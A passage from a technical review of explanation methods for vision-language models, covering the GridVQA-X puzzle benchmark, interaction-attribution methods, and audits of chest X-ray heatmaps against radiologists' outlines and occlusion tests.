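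The other is the use of 50 trees, which Xu and colleagues train on the same copies, without the random resampling that normally makes such trees differ. With the same data and the same rule for choosing splits, the trees come out identical, so averaging them gives the same result as using one. Any gain must again come from randomness that the description leaves out. In a separate experiment, they gave the trees different masked copies, and the explanations were more robust on images unlike those in the original data.

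The reported running times of 150 to 240 milliseconds for 50 to 200 masked copies probably exclude the time the model takes to generate its replies. At the speed Xiong and colleagues measured for RISE, 1,000 masks would take about 39 seconds.

Someone who uses a model only through an online service can test its heatmaps by changing the text description, even though they cannot replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the heatmap for a disease the patient doesn't have highlights the same regions as the heatmap for the true disease, the heatmaps show where something conspicuous is in the image but reveal little about the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues compared several sources and styles of text and found that very short prompts gave the lowest overlap with the experts' outlines. They always paired an image with its true disease, so they did not test descriptions of the wrong disease.

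## Puzzles with a known relevant region (GridVQA-X)

Most attribution methods explain the image and the text separately. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that such explanations miss the joint effect of the two and can mislead. In his example, a model reads a chest X-ray and a clinical note and diagnoses pneumonia. A heatmap highlights cloudy areas in the lungs, and a separate explanation of the note highlights the word "cough". A doctor would find both explanations plausible, but they would look the same even if the model had ignored the X-ray and relied on "cough", which often appears with pneumonia in the training data.

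Agarwal proposes three requirements for explaining a multimodal model:

- Influence: if replacing one input with a neutral one, such as a blank image, changes the output by $\Delta f$, the explanation of that input must change by at least $\alpha\,\Delta f - \beta$, where $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$ are constants.
- Faithfulness: keeping only the highlighted parts of an input should preserve the output, and removing them should change it. These are the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, applied to each input in turn.
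- Stability: a small change that preserves the meaning of one input should barely alter the explanation of that input or of the others.

If blanking the X-ray doesn't change the model's output, $\Delta f$ is zero and the influence formula permits any change in the heatmap. Agarwal wants explanations to reveal when a model ignored the image, but the formula doesn't require this.

### What an interaction is

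Image and question interact if the model's output cannot be written as one effect of the image plus one effect of the question. Four runs of the model are enough to measure this:

$$\text{interaction} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{image}) - f(\text{question}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The table compares two invented models by their confidence in an answer:

| Input | Joint model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
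| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Image only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Interaction | 0.4 | 0 |

In the joint model, neither input has any effect by itself, and the whole rise of 0.4 comes from their interaction. In the additive model, each input adds 0.4 whether or not the other is present. Blanking the image lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 in both models, so a test that changes one input at a time, as all of Agarwal's formulas do, can't distinguish the two models.

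Averaging heatmaps doesn't help. When a method scores the image without the question, the image's measured effect in the joint model is zero, and averaging many such heatmaps still gives zero. Scoring the image with the question present gives an effect of 0.4, but the result is the same in the additive model.

### How the puzzles work

Agarwal also called for artificial tasks in which the contribution of each input is known. He helped build one such task, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), which uses grids of coloured shapes. A typical question is "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" The blue pentagons to the left of the circle are the targets, and the circle is the anchor. Targets and anchors make up the relevant region, and all other objects are distractors.

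A program chooses the question, places the anchors, puts the targets where they satisfy every spatial relation, and fills part of the remaining grid with distractors. It produces sparse and dense grids and five types of question:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute only | Is there any red circle? |
| Shape only | Is there any circle left of a pentagon? |
| Colour only | Is there any red object left of a blue object? |
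| Mixed | Is there any red circle left of a blue pentagon? |
| Comparison | Are there more red circles than blue pentagons? |

Spatial questions can have one, two or three anchors, and Belsare and colleagues call this number the depth. With two anchors, for example, a target might have to be left of a blue circle and above a red square. Most question types have a counting version and a yes-or-no version.

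The team explained two copies of MDETR, a model that locates the objects mentioned in a text. They trained both copies to draw boxes around those objects and then to answer questions. The spatial model learned from puzzles that require using the spatial relations. The shortcut model learned from puzzles in which every object matching the target's description is in the right place, so it could count all blue pentagons and ignore "left of the red circle".

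The spatial model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every group of puzzles. The shortcut model scored 100% on its own kind of puzzle but only 49% on the spatial ones. On sparse grids, it correctly answered 8% of the mixed counting questions with two anchors, compared with 100% of the attribute-only questions. This is good evidence that it ignored spatial relations. Belsare and colleagues also tested four general vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-30B, but only for accuracy. On sparse grids, these models correctly answered 20 to 32% of the mixed counting questions with one anchor.

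### Excluding other routes to the answer

Knowing the relevant region of a puzzle does not guarantee that the model uses it. Belsare and colleagues therefore designed the spatial puzzles to defeat four kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Countermeasure | How often the shortcut still works |
|---|---|---|
| Give the most common answer | Balance the yes and no answers | 37% for sparse mixed counting with three anchors |
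| Count all matching objects | Put matching objects in the wrong places | 36% |
| Rely on the most common kind of object | Vary whether the target is the most common kind | About 44% on average, where this balancing applies |
| Ignore one anchor | Add a matching object that violates only that anchor's relation | 16–17% for dense mixed counting with two anchors |

They prove that a model that ignores an anchor will count too many objects, provided the extra object is present. But the program leaves out the extra object if no suitable cell exists, which may explain why the shortcut still succeeds in 16 to 17% of cases. Counting too many objects also doesn't change the answer to a yes-or-no question if the correct answer is yes. The shortcut model was right on 46 to 62% of the spatial yes-or-no questions, so these questions give weaker evidence about its reasoning than the counting questions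 do.

The proof covers models that ignore part of the information, but a model could also use all the information in an unexpected way. For example, it could count every blue pentagon and subtract those that are not left of the circle. Its answer would always be right, even though its calculation used pentagons outside the relevant region. Adding or removing one of those pentagons would not change the answer, because the model would count it and then subtract it. High accuracy therefore cannot rule out such a strategy, and neither can tests that change one object at a time or edit real images and compare the answers. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal computation.

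The definition of the relevant region is also too narrow. If the question asks how many blue pentagons are to the left of the red circle, turning a green square there into a blue pentagon raises the correct count by one. This contradicts Belsare and colleagues' claim that changing a distractor can never change the answer. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is no, there are no targets and the region contains only the anchors, but the model must still check that the area left of the circle contains no blue pentagon.

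### Three methods for finding interactions

The first method in the comparison is *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022). It uses the same four-part formula as above but replaces missing inputs with averages over other images and questions. This separates the model's output into an additive part and an interaction, and DIME then explains each part with LIME. On artificial data with known contributions, DIME's explanations correlated with the correct ones at 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LIME alone.

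*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes the interaction between each image patch and each word. For each pair, it hides random sets of the other patches and words, measures the model's output with and without the patch and the word, and averages the interaction over these sets. Averaging over the words of the question gives one heatmap. With 128 random sets, this took 70 seconds per question on a laptop.

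MultiViz is a larger tool with several views of a model, but GridVQA-X tests only its gradient heatmaps. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, calculate how the gradient for a word changes when a pixel changes:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_{\text{word}}\,\partial x_{\text{pixel}}}.$$

This is zero everywhere for an additive model. Like an ordinary gradient, it can also be close to zero when the model is almost certain of its answer, even if the interaction is strong.

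### Scores on the spatial model

Belsare and colleagues measured the share of the heatmap inside the relevant region and the overlap (IoU) after an automatic threshold. The table gives both in per cent, with the reported spread, for mixed questions on the spatial model:

| Question and grid | Score | DIME | MultiSHAP | MultiViz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, one anchor, sparse | Share | 29.6 ± 9.7 | 60.4 ± 24.0 | 47.9 ± 14.6 |
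| | IoU | 25.9 ± 10.1 | 51.1 ± 26.1 | 5.2 ± 2.8 |
| Counting, three anchors, dense | Share | 27.9 ± 7.0 | 47.1 ± 15.4 | 44.9 ± 9.8 |
| | IoU | 18.7 ± 7.8 | 45.6 ± 19.6 | 4.3 ± 2.3 |
| Yes or no, one anchor, sparse | Share | 17.4 ± 9.4 | 43.3 ± 20.5 | 34.8 ± 18.4 |
| | IoU | 17.7 ± 11.5 | 44.0 ± 21.5 | 6.5 ± 4.7 |

MultiSHAP locates objects best, but its scores vary widely. It also highlights matching objects in the wrong places, such as blue pentagons to the right of the circle. Belsare and colleagues conclude that it cannot represent the spatial relation. A likely reason is that the relation involves the pentagon, the circle and the words together, while MultiSHAP measures only pairs. MultiSHAP also hides the circle in many of its runs. Without the circle, the model cannot apply "left of" and may count every pentagon, including those on the right that don't affect its answer when the picture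 is complete.

DIME spreads its scores widely. For attribute-only counting, its share rises from 26.7% on sparse grids to 41.4% on dense ones, while its IoU stays at about 28%. Dense grids can contain more targets, so even a uniform heatmap would score higher on them. The tables do not include a uniform heatmap, so they do not show how much of each score is due to region size. Region size may also explain part of the drop from counting to yes-or-no questions, which tend to have fewer targets.

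MultiViz's low IoU alone exaggerates its error, since nearly half of its heatmap lies inside the relevant region in the counting examples. A heatmap that highlighted only a twentieth of the region and nothing outside it would have an IoU of 0.05 despite perfect precision. MultiViz's scattered points are still hard to read.

### Can the methods detect the shortcut?

MultiSHAP placed an average of 68.9% of its heatmap in the relevant region for the shortcut model and 61.6% for the spatial model. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the method favours shortcuts, but this comparison changes the puzzles as well as the model. The shortcut puzzles contain no blue pentagons in the wrong places, so the objects that the shortcut model counts are exactly the targets, and a perfectly faithful heatmap for that model could place 100% of its mass in the region.

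The attribute-only questions also count against their conclusion. These questions contain no spatial relation for the shortcut model to ignore, and both models answer them correctly. Yet on dense grids, MultiSHAP's share for counting is 69.2% for the spatial model and 85.2% for the shortcut model. This gap is larger than the average, so something other than the shortcut must contribute to it.

A fairer test runs both models on the same spatial puzzles. For the shortcut model, a faithful heatmap should then highlight pentagons on both sides of the circle. Belsare and colleagues include this test, but their detailed tables only show results for each model on its own kind of puzzle. MultiViz gave both models about the same average share, 44%, but the puzzles differed and the share isn't broken down between targets and anchors, so it provides little evidence about whether MultiViz missed the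 shortcut.

The team also tested EMAP and InterSHAP, which each give one number for how strongly image and text interact. The team expected this number to rise with the number of anchors. For mixed counting questions, it fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three under EMAP, and from 0.921 to 0.629 under InterSHAP. However, additional anchors mainly add relations between objects within the image, so they need not increase the share of the output that comes from combining image and text.

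Belsare and colleagues also fault EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, but that result is reasonable because the model needs the question to identify which objects to count and the image to count them. A high interaction score therefore shows that a model combines its inputs, but not that it does so correctly. The same caution applies to *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which uses InterSHAP scores as evidence that its training method encourages richer interactions.

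### From grids to photographs and scans

Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that their grids lack the noise and complexity of real images. The grids also favour methods that hide parts of an image, because filling a cell with the background colour produces another ordinary grid, whereas a black square on an X-ray looks unnatural. A method that does well on grids may therefore do worse on scans.

The same confusion between matching objects can occur with photographs. When Lyu and colleagues applied DIME to LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs, the heatmap highlighted the wrong object in 8 of 118 cases, one that shared the property in question. In one case, the question concerned a white dog's paws and the heatmap highlighted a white cat. They attributed these errors to the model. MultiSHAP's errors on the spatial model suggest that the explanation may instead highlight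 objects the model did not rely on. Without a known relevant region, it's hard to tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

MultiViz did better in a different test on photographs. Liang, Lyu and colleagues asked people to predict LXMERT's answers from MultiViz's explanations. People who saw separate explanations of image and text were right 55% of the time, those who also saw interactions between the two were right 65% of the time, and those who saw every view in the tool were right 82% of the time. Only three people took part in each condition, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest the full tool can be useful even though its gradient heatmaps score poorly on grids.

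In medicine, the importance of interactions depends on the model. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) studied models that predict brain tumour survival from tissue images and gene activity. Interactions accounted for only 3 to 5% of the output, so the models were nearly additive. Explaining each input separately remains valid for such models, contrary to Agarwal's general claim. The paper's printed formula may underestimate interactions, since it would give only 33% for the joint model in the earlier example, where the correct value is 100%. The team's software gave 99.7% in a similar test, so it may use a different formula.

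The measured interaction also depends on what replaces the missing input. Swift and colleagues measured an interaction of 3% in one of their models when they used average values and 12% when they used zeros. MultiSHAP fills hidden patches with zeros, so on medical scans part of the interaction it finds may come from the unnatural images this creates.

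## Two audits of chest X-ray heatmaps against radiologists' markings

In GridVQA-X, a program places every object, so researchers know which ones matter for a question. Nobody knows this for a real chest X-ray, so researchers compare heatmaps with outlines that radiologists draw around a disease. An outline shows where the disease is, but not whether the model used that area.

### Radiologists as a benchmark

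In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Many later comparisons have used their data and method. The seven methods were Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion, according to *Solving the 'black box'*, an AuntMinnie article for radiologists. The team used three types of convolutional network, none of which took text as input, and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and network type.

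*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) describes how two groups of radiologists outlined the conditions in the same test images. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines, and three others with 9 to 18 years of experience drew a second set that served as a human benchmark. The heatmaps fell short of this benchmark. Grad-CAM's gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes, and Grad-CAM located conditions better when the model was more confident. The outlines became CheXlocalize, a public dataset that both heatmap audits in later studies could use.

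*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured the gap with the pointing game. On 520 findings from this data, the point that radiologists chose as most representative fell inside the reference outline 89% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside it 58% of the time for a convolutional network and 38% for a vision transformer. *XBench* (2025) extended such comparisons to vision-language models.

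### How far position alone goes

Many diseases tend to appear in the same place on a chest X-ray. An enlarged heart is always in the lower middle of a frontal X-ray, whereas a nodule can appear almost anywhere in the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network had a hit rate of 96% for enlarged hearts at one hospital and 5% for thickening of the lung lining at another.

A researcher can measure how much of such a score comes from position alone by averaging radiologists' outlines of the same disease across many patients. The resulting anatomical average shows where the disease usually lies. It contains no information about the individual patient, so its score is the overlap a heatmap could achieve from the name of the disease alone.

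Qiu used simpler controls. He converted each heatmap into a box, then made three control boxes of the same size by shifting the original, placing it at random or putting it in the centre of the image. The heatmap had to outperform the best of the three controls. A box counted as correct if at least 10% of its area lay inside the radiologist's box.

ChestX-ray14 has 984 boxes for eight findings. Its control for enlarged hearts was always correct, so this finding could not be used to test heatmaps. On the other seven findings, class activation mapping, which Grad-CAM generalises, beat the controls on two, and Grad-CAM beat them on three. On CheXlocalize, each method succeeded on two of eight findings. Grad-CAM's average accuracy there was 59.8%, compared with 60.6% for its controls.

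The radiologists' own outlines passed the test on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group supplied the reference, so a good heatmap could pass it too.

Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found a similar dependence on position when they asked general models to locate diseases. GPT-4 did well on diseases with a fixed anatomical location but struggled with those whose location varies.

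Qiu's own method, PACE, combines two maps by multiplying the class activation map by one that shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The combined map beat its position controls for locating disease on five of the seven findings in ChestX-ray14, more than either standard method did. But when Qiu compared all three methods with an occlusion map of the classifier, PACE explained the model least faithfully.

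### The Hyderabad audit

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the heatmaps of four vision-language models with radiologists' markings and anatomical averages. The models were MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays; the medical models MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5; and the general model LLaVA-1.5. MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference, accepted the study.

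The Russian technology site iXBT describes the main results in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"). The study used three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. MAIRA-2 matched the markings best, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. On typical cases, in which the disease lay near its usual place, the heatmaps were no more accurate than the anatomical averages. The evidence that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma could locate disease from the image itself came only from atypical cases.

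The iXBT article concludes that the models often highlighted the place where a disease is most common instead of its actual location. But the result for typical cases doesn't establish this, because the two places coincide there. In this invented example, the marked region covers 10% of the image, and the table gives the share of each heatmap's mass inside it:

| Heatmap | Typical case | Atypical case |
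|---|---|---|
| Anatomical average | 40% | 3% |
| Model that finds the disease in the image | 40% | 40% |
| Model that marks the usual place | 40% | 3% |
| Even heatmap | 10% | 10% |

Typical cases, where the disease appears in its usual place, cannot show whether a model finds the disease or just marks that place. A developer who calibrates heatmaps on mostly typical cases might therefore give a high weight to a method that hardly responds to the image.

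The two models differ on atypical cases, but the anatomical average is a weak baseline there. A uniform heatmap, with the same value everywhere, scores 10%, while the anatomical average scores 3%. The heatmaps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma must also beat a uniform heatmap or a randomly placed box to show that the models found the disease. The press accounts give the models' ranking but no scores, so they don't show how large the advantage on atypical cases was.

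The New Indian Express reports that, in a further experiment, removing diagnostic information made the models worse at locating disease. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap.

That is possible, but the name of a disease also specifies which abnormality the model has to find. A radiologist would outline a small pneumothorax less reliably if nobody had said which abnormality to mark. Qiu notes that the radiologist who drew each box in ChestX-ray14 saw the name of the finding first. Naming a disease the patient doesn't have would be a better test of Faizan's explanation. If the heatmap moved to where that disease usually appears, the name alone would be enough to determine the heatmap's position.

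### What the two radiologists preferred

The Hyderabad team also had two radiologists judge heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with the marked regions, but the radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggested that radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader heatmap may be more useful to them.

IoU heavily penalises highlighting too large an area. A highlighted area that contains the whole marked region but is four times as large has an IoU of 0.25, while one that covers only half of the marked region and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5. A radiologist could reasonably prefer the first, because the second misses half of the disease.

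The size of the reference outlines also affects the results. On the 1,294 findings in CheXlocalize that both groups of radiologists had marked, Qiu found that the benchmark outline typically had only 68% of the area of the reference outline. When he tested the benchmark outlines against the reference using IoU, they beat their position controls on seven of eight findings. When he swapped the two groups, so that the benchmark outlines served as the reference, the number fell to four.

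For such reasons, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a radiology model, rejects overlap as a measure of the quality of attention heatmaps. A model can attend to the right region even if its heatmap doesn't trace the exact edge of a lesion. The report instead treats it as a sign of quality that the heatmap for one X-ray changes when the question changes from pneumothorax to rib fractures. But a heatmap that only showed the average location of each disease would change in the same way without using the image.

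Both the overlap score and the radiologists' ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. With only two readers, the preference for MedGemma may also reflect individual taste.

Heatmaps could still help flag wrong answers if plausible ones mostly accompanied correct answers. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model, with X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the heart and lungs, then used this number to separate correct positive findings from false alarms.

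At the training hospital, concentration scored 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the vision transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Concentration is a cruder measure than overlap with a marked disease, since a heatmap can lie on the wrong part of a lung. Given this limitation, the experiment gives little support to the idea that an answer is more trustworthy when its heatmap looks sensible.

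### Three tests of MedGemma's heatmaps

The audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan combines overlap with an occlusion test, so it can distinguish a heatmap that misses the disease from one that misrepresents the model. It covers the original MedGemma-4B and versions fine-tuned to give the same answer when someone rewords the question. One fine-tuning method changed five layers and the other changed all 34. The audit also covers two vision-language models that specialise in X-rays, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, and a general one, Qwen3-VL-8B. Two chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, serve as controls to show that a heatmap can pass the localisation tests.

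| Test | Main images | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box overlap | 637 from PadChest | How much of a marked box the brightest patches cover | Shifted, distant and differently sized boxes |
| Outlines | 643 from CheXlocalize | How much of the heatmap lies inside an outline, and where it peaks | Shuffled pairings, two classifiers |
| Occlusion | 474 from PadChest for MedGemma | Rank correlation between the heatmap and the effect of hiding each patch | Other grey levels or fills |

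### Overlap with boxes and outlines

For the first test, Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the attention from the last text token over layers 10 to 20 and kept the brightest tenth. They used coverage, which their related paper *PSF-Med* (2026) defines as the share of the box that this bright area fills. For the original MedGemma, the results were:

| Box | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's box | 0.037 |
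| Shifted box | 0.042 |
| Box of random size | 0.048 |
| Distant random box | 0.052 |

The true box had the lowest coverage of the four, but its 95% confidence interval (0.031 to 0.044) includes the value for the shifted box. The result therefore shows that attention located disease no better than chance, but does not show that attention systematically missed disease. The fine-tuned versions and other groups of layers showed the same pattern.

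All four values are also surprisingly low, since the brightest tenth of the image would fill about 10% of any box on average if it were scattered at random. The brightest patches must therefore lie mostly outside all of these boxes, perhaps along the edges of the image.

On CheXlocalize, no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its mass inside the radiologists' outlines. This figure means little by itself, because a heatmap spread evenly over the image would typically reach 19% on the test images, based on the median outline size Qiu found. Sadanandan and Behzadan used the validation images, where the outlines may cover a different share of the image. The DenseNet control, which passed the test, put only 21% of its heatmap mass inside the outlines.

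A comparison with shuffled pairings is more informative. The table shows results for MedGemma with five fine-tuned layers and for the DenseNet. Pixel precision averages the precision over all possible thresholds:

| Heatmap | Peak inside the outline | Gain over shuffled (points) | Mass inside the outline | Gain in pixel precision over shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 21.0% | 12.0 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
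| Attention times gradient | 39.7% | 17.1 | 0.176 | 0.103 |
| Rollout | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.073 | about 0 |
| Winsor-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | 7.9% | −0.2 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| DenseNet with Grad-CAM | 37.5% | 12.5 | 0.209 | 0.074 |

Rollout and Winsor-CAM clearly failed. Rollout's peak almost never fell inside an outline. This would fit the AtMan experiments, which found artefacts at the last image patches in text-generating models.

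The other two MedGemma heatmaps did contain information about location. For the version with all layers fine-tuned, attention times gradient beat the shuffled control on at least one measure for eight of the ten diseases. The other two diseases had only eight cases and one case.

In the table, the DenseNet's gains on CheXlocalize are smaller than those of attention times gradient on MedGemma, both for the peak and for pixel precision. The difference between the classifier and MedGemma is therefore less clear on this dataset than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest when they conclude that the classifiers produced larger gains than the vision-language models.

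The Hyderabad audit gives another reason to doubt these gains. If shuffling pairs a heatmap with the outline of a different disease, the heatmap can score higher than the shuffled control by marking where the disease named in the question usually appears. A map of that disease's average location would be a stricter control.

### Hiding one patch at a time

The occlusion test checks whether the highlighted patches influence the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan computed the rank correlation between each heatmap and the occlusion map, which shows how much hiding each patch lowers the model's preference for its answer. A faithful heatmap should have a clearly positive correlation.

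With raw attention, the correlation was −0.098 for the original model, −0.050 after fine-tuning five layers and −0.168 after fine-tuning all of them. These numbers use signed changes, so a patch ranks low if hiding it makes the model more certain of its answer. In a second comparison, the team ignored the sign and ranked patches by the size of the change alone:

| Method | Original MedGemma | Five layers fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned |
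|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Attention times gradient | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | +0.052 | +0.040 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

Four of the six methods gave higher scores to patches that mattered less. RISE's results did not match occlusion's, although both methods work by changing the image. MedGemma's output hardly changed under RISE's random masks, and the heatmaps were almost uniform even with 1,500 masks.

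Duplicated evidence doesn't explain MedGemma's negative correlations well. Occlusion underrates evidence that is repeated across patches, so a disease that extends over many patches could also produce negative correlations. But the original model's occlusion map had 14.8% of its mass inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% for its attention heatmap, so the marked regions influenced the answers more than attention indicated.

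Qwen3-VL shows the opposite pattern. Its attention heatmap had 19.8% of its mass inside the radiologists' boxes, while its occlusion map had only 3.1%. The attention heatmap looks much more plausible, but its correlation with the effect of hiding patches was −0.117. Duplicated evidence is still a possible explanation.

These two models show a problem with calibration by marked regions. A developer who weights methods by their overlap with the boxes would favour occlusion for MedGemma and attention for Qwen3-VL. If the occlusion maps are right, the developer would be favouring the more faithful heatmap for MedGemma but the less faithful one for Qwen3-VL. These cases can only be distinguished by changing the image, which is why Xiong and colleagues verify their marked regions by editing the disease.

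LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, which leaves little for a heatmap to explain. Only 0.5% of its occlusion map fell inside the boxes, which Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite as evidence that the model barely uses the image. This evidence is weaker, because a model could rely heavily on areas outside the boxes.

Fine-tuning MedGemma for consistency did not make its heatmaps more faithful. The version with all layers fine-tuned changed its answers least when someone reworded a question, but its attention had the most negative correlation in the first comparison. It gave the same answer with the image removed on up to 77.9% of questions.

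### How general the failure is

On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the dataset from the two Hanoi hospitals, the correlations for MedGemma's attention were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The heatmaps were still poor guides to what the model used. The earlier negative correlations therefore depend on the images or the questions, not on the model alone.

CheXagent does not expose its attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random area of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 when they filled the area with grey and 0.692 when they blurred it. Because the effect was stronger with blurring, the unnatural grey square probably did not cause the result.

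CheXagent therefore used the marked regions on VinDr-CXR, but probably used them much less, if at all, on PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the difference to the style of the annotations, which may match the model's training data better on VinDr-CXR. The datasets may also differ in the diseases and questions they contain, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a model that passes the test on one dataset needs to be tested again on another.

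The two classifiers passed the tests against CheXlocalize outlines, but Sadanandan and Behzadan report no correlation between the classifiers' heatmaps and a patch-by-patch occlusion map. This makes the classifiers a weaker control, because it is unclear how high a correlation a good heatmap would reach in the occlusion test.

The classifiers' advantage was also small on insertion. The DenseNet scored 0.690 when patches appeared in the order of its heatmap and 0.666 when they appeared at random, a statistically reliable difference of 0.024. The differences for the vision-language models were no larger than 0.024 in either direction, so the size of the effect may differ little between the two groups.

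Sadanandan and Behzadan do not conclude that all explanations of vision-language models fail, and they have not tested every attribution method. The patches may be too coarse for small lesions, particularly for Qwen3-VL, which they tested on an 8 by 8 grid to save memory. Replacing the grey that filled the hidden patches did not produce a positive correlation, so the choice of grey is unlikely to explain the main result.

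### Why averaging would keep the error

Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test averages of their heatmaps. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows when averaging cannot help. For one image with $P$ patches, let $h_{j,p}$ be the score from method $j$ and $c_p$ the effect of hiding patch $p$. The covariance between the two maps is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p (h_{j,p}-\mu_j)(c_p-\mu_c),$$

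where $\mu_j$ and $\mu_c$ are the mean values of the maps. It is positive if the heatmap tends to be brighter where hiding a patch has a larger effect. For the average $\bar h$ of $J$ heatmaps, the sums can be rearranged to give

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar h,c)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c).$$

If three methods have covariances of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their average has a covariance of −0.2. Any other mix with positive weights would also have a negative covariance. This is a form of shared error, which we can detect by using the occlusion map as an outside reference.

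Averaging can even strengthen the negative relationship. An ordinary correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both maps. Suppose two heatmaps vary equally strongly, each has an ordinary correlation of −0.25 with the occlusion map, and their correlation with each other is 0.2. The average then has a correlation of

$$\frac{-0.25}{\sqrt{(1+0.2)/2}}\approx-0.32.$$

Averaging weakens only what the two heatmaps don't share, so the smoother heatmap is a more consistent mistake.

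The argument does not strictly apply to the audit's results, because Sadanandan and Behzadan report rank correlations. These ignore how far apart the scores are, whereas an average depends on it. In this invented example, hiding patch 1 has the smallest effect and hiding patch 6 the largest:

| Patch | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.045 |
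| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.450 |
| Rank correlation with occlusion | −0.14 | −0.43 | +0.43 |

Each heatmap highlights one of the two most influential patches but ranks most of the others in the wrong order. The average highlights both, so its rank correlation is positive. The covariances of A and B are also positive, although their rank correlations are negative.

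Attention heatmaps often have a few very bright patches, so this case is plausible. Given the audit's figures, an average of the six methods would probably also fail on PadChest. Testing this directly would take little work, since it needs only the existing heatmaps and occlusion maps.

The argument does apply to rank correlations when the methods vote by Borda count. If every method's ranking correlates negatively with the occlusion ranking, the total points must also correlate negatively with it. In the example, a Borda count would keep the negative relationship that the plain average removes.

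A negative weight would invert a misleading heatmap, but Decker and colleagues' procedure for tuning weights doesn't allow one. Using one would also be risky, because a negative weight for attention would suit PadChest, where the correlation is negative, but not VinDr-CXR, where it is slightly positive.

Chapagai and colleagues observed a similar reversal when they added heatmap concentration to a detector of wrong answers. For the convolutional network, the detector gave concentration a weight of −0.071 when fitted at the training hospital and +0.348 when refitted on the Hanoi X-rays. With the original weight, the detector performed worse in Hanoi than one that used only the model's confidence and its agreement across slightly altered copies of the image.

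## Checking that the marked region drives the answer (MedGround-Bench)

Xiong and colleagues built MedGround-Bench, a test set of chest X-rays for which they had checked that the marked region influenced the model's answer. They did this by making realistic changes to the images (counterfactual edits) and seeing whether the answer changed. This brings real X-rays closer to generated puzzles, but each check holds for only one model.

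### Three filters

The questions come from the datasets ImaGenome (1,405 questions), VinDr-CXR (2,108) and PadChest-GR (2,657). Each question asks whether an X-ray shows a finding that the dataset records for it, so the correct answer is always yes. Six models answered every question twice, once in a single word and once after reasoning step by step. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of Gemma3, MedGemma-4B and its successor MedGemma1.5-4B.

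A question stayed in the test set for a particular model and answer mode only if it passed three filters:

1. The model answers correctly.
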